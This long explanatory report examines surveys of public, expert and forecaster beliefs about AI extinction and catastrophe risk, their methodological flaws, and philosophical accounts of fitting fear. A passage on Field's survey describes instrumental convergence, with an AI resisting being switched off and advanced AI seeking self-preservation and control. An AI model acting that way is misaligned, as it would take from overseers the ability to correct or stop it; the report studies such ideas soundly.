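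The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, the speaker helped write the paper, and people who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. About 31 percent of those who answered before the event didn't answer afterwards, and the unconvinced may have been more likely to leave. The audience was also unusual, because it already put the chance at 50 percent before the talk, which few members of the public would do.

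The Harvard survey found only a small change in priority. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Total agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. The statement also places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree with it without putting AI ahead of anything. Information can raise people's estimates of the danger, but the survey doesn't show that it makes them rank AI above the issues they vote on.

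### Loose answers and missing choices

The simplest explanation for the gap between belief and priority is that many people don't really hold the belief. A respondent who has heard something alarming about AI might tell a pollster that it is likely to drive humanity extinct, then forget the question ten minutes later. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, made a similar point, saying that the public is still forming its opinion of AI and that nothing about that opinion is stable.

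The Harvard results suggest that even interested people are often unsure of their estimates. Before the event, only 17 percent were very or completely confident in their answer, and 39 percent changed it within about an hour. Many Americans who answer a poll about AI have probably thought about it less than people who attend an evening lecture.

But loose answers can't easily explain the whole gap. Only about 2 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. If everyone who firmly expected extinction ranked AI that high, firm believers would be at most about 2 percent of voters, which seems far too few when 27 percent said they expected it. Suppose instead that half of the 27 percent answered loosely and ranked AI like the rest of the public. Then about 9 percent of the firm believers put AI in their top two, and loose answers don't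 explain why the other 91 percent didn't.

Some of them may have thought that extinction was likely but centuries away. Others may have seen no way to vote on it. Daniller and colleagues found that in July, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of twelve issues. The share for the budget deficit was 33 percent. A voter who sees no difference between two candidates on AI has little reason to choose between them on that issue, however worried she is.

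Politicians in turn have little reason to take clear positions on AI if they think voters don't care. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6 percent of senior congressional staff surveyed expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation. Low priority among voters and a lack of clear choices from politicians can therefore reinforce each other. The data centre measures were an exception because they gave voters a direct yes-or-no choice about one part of the industry.

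### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanations are distance and competition from more urgent problems. They work together, because people can put off a distant danger and there are always more urgent problems to deal with. Loose survey answers probably also account for a good part of the gap between concern and priority, and the lack of a clear choice between the parties may add to it. Lack of information explains why some people don't see the danger, but it is a much weaker explanation for why people who do see it rank it low. The evidence for death avoidance is weak. Misjudged growth is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested whether it affects priorities.

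None of the three studies asked people to rank AI against inflation or health care, so they test these explanations only indirectly. A better experiment would randomly tell people that experts who fear a catastrophe expect it either within five years or in fifty, then have everyone rank AI among ten ordinary political issues. If distance in time matters as much as it seems to, the five-year group should rank AI clearly higher. If both groups still put it near the bottom, competition from other problems or a lack of real belief would be the better explanation.

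## What AI researchers and forecasters believe

Most AI experts think AI will probably cause a deadly or very costly disaster by 2050, while the public thinks it probably won't. But members of the public usually give a higher chance of human extinction than experts do.

The figures on disaster come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will make predictions about AI over three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

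### Small disasters and large ones

In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

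A single airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system could meet the threshold for deaths. Forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by accidents and attacks involving military AI. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25 percent chance it would happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

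The panel also considered a far larger event, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

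If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of the danger to AI. The experts who attribute the most danger to AI expect it to play some part in almost any catastrophe. If progress is slow, AI's share of the danger falls to about 30 percent.

The overall chance of an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who accepts the experts' figures and thinks the slow and rapid scenarios are equally likely should put the chance by 2100 at about 6 percent. It is harder to say how likely the experts think rapid progress is. An earlier wave of the survey seemed to show this, but titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.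 Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes. Her best single guess for the share who will choose "rapid" is close to zero, because slower progress is more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected its description of the question.

Events since then suggest that the experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a large reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). This success makes it less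 plausible that AI in 2030 will be merely a capable assistant, and so moves the experts' own estimate of catastrophe some way from 2 percent towards 10, though one early result can't show that experts are generally too cautious.

The experts also disagreed a great deal, which these medians don't show. Across all the questions in the 2025 paper, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. But most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

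### The survey behind the 5 percent figure

The best-known expert figure on extinction dates from October 2023, when half of a large group of AI researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. They were answering the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

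The researchers invited about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them to take part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those invited, 2,778 answered.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This question had three versions, assigned at random, which differed in the cause and the time limit.

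| What respondents gave a chance for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, if machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 10 percent for extinction from losing control of AI and 5 percent for extinction from AI advances of any kind. The estimate for losing control should not be higher, because that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, but the gap may not reflect a mistake in reasoning. Researchers tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 when slightly more than half give at least 10. On the question about losing control, 51 percent did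 so, compared with 47 percent on the broader question, and that difference could easily be chance.

The 5 percent figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, including outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so it is not the researchers' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Grace thinks extinction may account for only a small part of the figure, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

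Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. These views are compatible. A patient can expect an operation to go well while knowing that one in twenty patients dies from it.

Other surveys of AI researchers give roughly similar results. The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent in the survey's 2016 and 2022 waves. Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers with a median of 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

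These numbers are old. The latest published results seem to be from the 2023 wave, when people answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she wrote that the results were still "coming soon".

### Can the survey be trusted?

Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more willing to answer, and that unworried researchers skipped the questions on extinction. Grace replies to both points in *FAQ* (2025).

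She answers the second one convincingly. The extinction questions seem to have few answers only because each version went to a random part of the sample. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who left or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5 percent.

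Self-selection is harder to rule out. Grace points out that the invitation didn't mention risk and that only about 10 percent of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had thought little or very little about these effects also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result can't have come only from people who were already worried.

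That still leaves the 85 percent who never answered. Among those who did, 58 percent put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5 percent or more. The median for all the researchers contacted would fall below 5 percent if fewer than $x$ of the people who didn't answer agreed, where

$$0.15\times 0.58+0.85\,x=0.50$$

and so $x\approx 0.49$. In other words, a gap of about 9 points between those who answered and those who didn't would be enough. A gap like that is quite possible. Women, for example, were a third less likely than average to take part, and those who did expected less extreme results. On the other hand, people who had studied in Asia also answered less often, and they gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment. The true median might well be 3 percent, but a median close to zero would require the people who didn't answer to hold very different views.

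Other critics object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, says that many questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines will one day outdo humans at everything. The question about long-run results does require that assumption, but the three versions of the other question don't, and people gave similar answers to them.

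Tim van Erven, who researches machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. This is a real weakness, since one person who answers 5 percent may be picturing an engineered virus and another a slow loss of political control. Neither had to explain how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objects that Grace and colleagues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspects that junior researchers were more likely to answer because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

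Some researchers also distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and often treats AI as a threat to humanity. Grace replies that her team spent much of the money paying respondents, to attract people who would not otherwise have taken part.

Perhaps the best reason for caution is that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey is therefore poor evidence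 that the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 or 15, though it is good evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger.

### What researchers worry about most

A newer survey seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked thousands of AI researchers in June and July 2024 to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, which the paper defined as advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7).

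O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction, as Grace's team does, treats researchers as if they could see the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it.

But the two results are compatible, because O'Donovan and colleagues measured priority rather than probability. Grace's respondents also ranked a present-day danger, misinformation, highest of the eleven dangers they rated, and 86 percent of them thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

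The 3 percent also leaves out answers on closely related topics. O'Donovan and colleagues put 4 percent of answers under alignment and control (whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control), 2 percent under advanced AI and 1 percent under disempowerment. Some answers fell into more than one category, so at most about 10 percent concerned existential risk or something close to it, which is still a small minority.

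Grace and O'Donovan also disagree about whose sample is better. Grace puts the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. Of these, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses (4.3 percent). The 15 percent response rate for Grace's survey counts everyone who answered anything, so it should be compared with the 7.6 percent. It is still about twice as high, probably because Grace's team paid people and O'Donovan's didn't. Grace's team also tested for bias more thoroughly, by looking up details about people who hadn't answered.

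### Forecasters against experts

Superforecasters are much less worried about extinction than people who study it. From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, rewarding accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

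| Group | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' estimate is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' range is so wide that the real difference could be much smaller or larger. It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions about politics and economics, but few of them had studied AI. The experts knew more about AI, but the tournament may have attracted experts who already took such dangers seriously. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

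Three years later, the organisers checked the 38 short-run forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given them 24.6 percent.

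This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters on extinction, since their low estimates may have rested partly on expecting AI to improve slowly. It doesn't establish that the experts are right, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win a mathematics competition can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

Informed people can remain far apart on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds most.

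### The most worried experts

People who work on AI safety give some of the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their average was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, though AI was the main subject of their work.

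These respondents answered in connection with an invitation-only summit on existential dangers, so they are not a representative sample of experts. People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible. Their estimates may still be right, since they have thought about the subject far more than most AI researchers have. Several of them distinguished between the two outcomes in the question, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance that humans would lose power.

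*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts, collected in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 risks from AI, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, as the most severe risk, with a 21.5 percent chance of such harm. With practical safeguards in place, the chance was still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

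The threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower here than in LEAP. More than a million deaths would qualify, compared with roughly 800 million in LEAP. So would a loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Fraud alone might cause a loss that large. LEAP's median expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach between $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025, and AI will presumably cause part of those losses.

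Even so, the Delphi experts seem more pessimistic than LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gives only about a 16 percent chance by 2031 to an event with the same $100 billion threshold and a minimum of just 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to one of their 24 risks alone. They may have been thinking of damage to democracy, which LEAP's question left out. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

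The answer format may have raised the figures too. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might put 20 percent on each level, which would count as a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent even with safeguards, which is a little suspicious. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers reflect what experts believe, and that a slightly different scale could have moved some risks across the 10 percent line. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for judging their likelihood.

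### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some see AI as a tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and gain control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

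The split matters because the two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. If a chatbot is a tool, making it more capable is like sharpening a saw, but if it might become an agent, greater capability also makes it better at getting around the people who want to stop it.

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the second view. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI that has to cure a disease and one that has to sell shoes would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent that. Only 21 percent of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. More of them, 47 percent, were familiar with the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests.

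Those who knew these concepts were less likely to see AI as a tool. Field also asked about scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15 percent thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

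The evidence for that is thin. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 percent of them is 4 people. The sample also included eight or so safety researchers, who surely knew the term and almost all disagreed that turning AI off is easy. Without them, the share of people familiar with the term who agreed would be nearer a quarter, and the remaining gap could be chance. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety.

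Field's own experiment suggests that sceptics don't mainly lack information. Each participant read a short text, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading can't replace years of study, and only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if sceptics mainly lacked information, the warnings should probably have changed their views a little more, as Nate Soares's talk at Harvard seems to have done for its audience.

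Experts agreed more widely on what to do. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent also thought people overstate those risks. In Grace's 2023 survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

### Where the public is more worried, and where it is less

The public is clearly more negative than experts about AI as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and took some of their questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Twenty-eight percent of the British public said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 9 percent of the researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain held much the same views as the rest.

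The difference comes mostly from the benefits each group expects. More than a third of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers. When choosing likely harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. This may explain why so many researchers are optimistic about AI and still give a 5 percent chance of disaster.

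The public also seems to rate particular dangers higher than experts do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed AI experts and American voters in October 2023 on how likely 18 large-scale risks from AI were and how much harm each would do. Voters thought the risks were both more likely and more harmful, according to a summary in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

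| Measure | Public | Experts | Who is more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 28% | 9% | Public |
| AI can't have a positive effect on people's lives | 36% | under 1% | Public |
| Likelihood and harm of 18 large-scale risks | higher | lower | Public |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | about 15% | 3% | Public |
| Chance that AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | Experts |

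The row on extinction is the least certain. It compares the median from the American survey that Elsey and Moss describe with the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but the people in AI safety who gave 25 percent are more worried than the public. The public's figure also depends on the answer format, since people give far lower estimates in odds than in percentages. A public estimate for an AI catastrophe would have been a better comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's ninth wave doesn't give one.

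In Grace's 2023 survey, 55 percent of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. That is a little odd, because the same researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent to a result as bad as extinction. Perhaps they thought the public was worried about the wrong things, such as robots that come to hate people, or that a 5 percent chance didn't justify the headlines.

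These estimates give some support to the idea that the public is vague about the danger. The public thinks an AI disaster that kills 50 people is only about twice as likely as human extinction, which would kill some 160 million times as many. Experts think the smaller disaster is about 20 times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters more than 180 times. These ratios are rough, because the estimates come from different surveys and the extinction question covers 50 more years. But many members of the public seem to answer both questions from a general sense of how dangerous AI is, while experts seem to think about how each event would have to happen. If the public adopted the experts' estimates, it would worry less about extinction and more about power cuts and cyberattacks.

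## What the right level of concern could mean

Compared with AI experts, the public thinks extinction from AI is more likely and a smaller disaster less likely. This difference alone doesn't show whether people worry too much or too little, because concern can be right or wrong in at least four ways.

A belief is accurate if the probability a person gives to an outcome is about what the evidence supports. An emotion is fitting if it matches its object, as fear does when it is in proportion to a real danger. A priority is proportionate if a problem gets the share of votes, attention and money it deserves compared with other problems. That share depends on how large the danger is and how much those resources would achieve. Worry is useful if it does more good than harm, for example by leading to a sensible law without making too many people miserable.

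Concern can meet one of these standards but not another. A nurse who knows how dangerous a virus is may still treat patients better if she feels calm. A government could spend the right amount on AI safety because an unrealistic film had frightened its voters.

### When fear fits

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explain what it means for an emotion to fit. According to Yao's *The good fit* (2023), they compare a fitting emotion to a true belief. Fear fits if the thing feared is fearsome. The fallacy in their title is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. If a widow's grief would harm her children, perhaps she ought not to grieve, but her grief still fits because her husband's death is a sorrow.

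People can easily make a similar mistake about AI. If someone says there is nothing to worry about because worrying won't help, they have given a reason not to feel fear, but not a reason to think the danger is small. A campaigner makes the reverse mistake if he decides the danger must be great because fear of it would get laws passed.

Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson separate fit from morality too sharply. For Yao, feeling the right emotion is a moral achievement as well as an intellectual one, because people have to care about the right things to see them properly. Someone who learns that everyone may die and shrugs could be failing both morally and intellectually. But Yao doesn't dispute that an emotion's effects are irrelevant to its accuracy, so the difference between fitting fear and useful fear still holds.

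Fear also has to be the right size. Clarke and Rawling make this point about blame in *True Blame*, where they say it can be an overreaction or an underreaction to an offence. It is hard to say how serious a risk must be to merit fear. In *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, an interview by Scarantino (2016), D'Arms points out that people can choke on cherries, yet cherries aren't dangerous. A danger has to be sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad, and forecasting can't establish how much is sufficient. Two parents may agree on how often heading a soccer ball causes concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous for children. D'Arms thinks they disagree about whether it merits fear. A rational alien without emotions would adjust its behaviour smoothly to every risk and see no point in classing some as dangers.

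Even if everyone agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was 5 percent, they could reasonably disagree about how frightened to be. Not every answer would be reasonable, though. Few people, for example, would call an airline safe if one in twenty of its flights crashed.

### Two people who seem to have it wrong

Frank thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, but he feels nothing about it. Hannah puts the chance at 0.4 percent, about the same as the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, but she lies awake most nights worrying about it.

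Frank believes extinction is likely but feels calm, and it is hard for both to be right. If extinction is as likely as he believes, his calm is inappropriate. If the danger is negligible, his calm is appropriate only by luck, because his belief is badly wrong.

Frank could reply that he doesn't mind whether humanity survives. Pål-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement*, a doctoral thesis, that whether an emotion fits depends on what the particular person cares about. If so, Frank's calm may fit his values, and anyone who objects to the calm has to object to the values. He could also say that he is being brave. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine a warrior in a battle his side must not lose. Fear wouldn't help him fight, so they think it best that he is unafraid, even though the situation is fearsome. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*,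 still holds that virtuous people don't fear everything worth fearing. This defence would be stronger if Frank worked on AI safety all day than if he spends his days fishing.

Hannah's estimate of a 1 in 250 chance that everyone dies may be accurate, though it is lower than most AI researchers' estimates. That chance isn't trivial, so some fear may be warranted. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, though, it comes to about 1 in 18,500 a year. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, mentions that cars killed about 50,000 Americans a year when psychologists first studied how people judge such dangers. That was more than 1 person in 5,000, and most people didn't lose sleep over it. If Hannah is right, AI is less likely to kill her in a given year than cars were to kill an American then, although AI would also kill everyone she knows.

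The case against losing sleep over AI risk is clearer if we ask whether it is useful, because it makes nobody safer and harms the person's health. A doctor could treat the insomnia without first deciding whether the fear is proportionate to the risk.

Frank's and Hannah's feelings don't show what they prioritise. Frank could give a tenth of his pension to AI safety research, and Hannah could vote based on petrol prices.

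### One person and a whole society

A society can give AI risk the right priority even if most of its members rarely think or worry about it. Aircraft inspectors, for example, protect passengers without frightening them.

A society can also do much more about extinction than one person can. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked 251 Americans how far different actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. If those ratings are roughly right, giving AI a low priority may be reasonable in one person's life but not in a national budget.

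Public worry can be useful because governments respond to it, but it doesn't always direct them to the right problem. Sunstein describes how, in the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's views with those of its own experts. Four of the public's five greatest health worries were hazardous waste sites, factories polluting rivers, radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents. The experts thought none of the four deserved a high level of concern. They ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution high, while the public put both at the bottom. The agency noted that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's views rather than the experts'.

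Fear can also do harm. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), also by Sunstein, treats public fear as a harm in itself and argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if doing so does more good than harm. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not arrive. Preventing extinction also means giving something up now for a later benefit, so acknowledging the danger can weaken the incentive to prevent it. A model can't show how strong this effect is in real life, where frightened people may also campaign for safety laws, but it gives a reason to doubt that more worry always leads to more prevention.

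### What people count as risky

The public and the experts at the Environmental Protection Agency may have been answering different questions. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues had experts and several groups of lay people compare 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest. The experts rated it much less risky, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did.

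For 25 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with estimates of yearly deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But the researchers could predict the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly from how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought it was that a mishap would be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. People also saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable.

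Extinction from AI would probably score about as badly as nuclear power did with Slovic's participants. It is a new risk, most people have no say in the systems that might cause it, and it would kill everyone. Those participants didn't rate AI, but if people judge it the same way, part of their concern is about who imposes the danger and whether anyone can stop it, which an expert's probability estimate doesn't measure.

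According to Sunstein, Slovic sees a "rival rationality" in these lay judgments that deserves respect. Slovic has a point, because a society may reasonably spend more to protect people from a danger that others impose on them than from one they choose, such as mountain climbing. But dread can be a reason to care more about a danger without being evidence that the danger is likely, and the lay groups also seemed to be wrong about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in any year. Some respondents may have been counting later deaths from cancer, which would narrow the gap.

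Sunstein replies to Slovic that what matters most of the time is the actual risk. People tend to think an event is likely if examples come to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. They overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein adds that people with strong emotions about a danger often ignore how small its probability is. In one experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1 percent or 100 percent.

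Hannah may be an example of this. If she pictures her children dying, a 0.4 percent chance and a 40 percent chance could feel much the same to her. The public as a whole doesn't seem to ignore probability so completely, since YouGov found far more concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about aliens doing so. The argument also works best against fears of very unlikely events. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) starts from the premise that most high-consequence events have tiny probabilities, but a 5 percent chance of extinction wouldn't be tiny.

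Sunstein also writes in *Misfearing* (2006) that people sometimes neglect serious risks, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that they are far more likely to protect themselves if something reminds them of cases that went wrong. Nobody can remember a human extinction, but films and news about rogue AI agents may partly take the place of such memories. The availability heuristic could therefore make people worry about AI either too much or too little.

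*Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a reply to Sunstein, argues that cultural values shape how both experts and the public judge risk, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's judgments as errors. Values can explain why one person dreads powerful companies and another dreads regulation. But the chance that AI kills everyone is the same for liberals and conservatives, so values alone can't easily justify the 17-point gap in concern between them.

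### The public's own threshold

Researchers can also ask people what standard they would set. Coleman and colleagues did this in five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, with 2,147 people in the United States and China. They asked about extinction from any cause, not only AI.

In the first study, the median estimate among 185 Americans was a 5 percent chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years. Their median answer was 30 percent when asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent, though both differences from the American figures could be due to chance. The threshold was higher than the person's own estimate for 71 percent of respondents in the United States and 64 percent in China.

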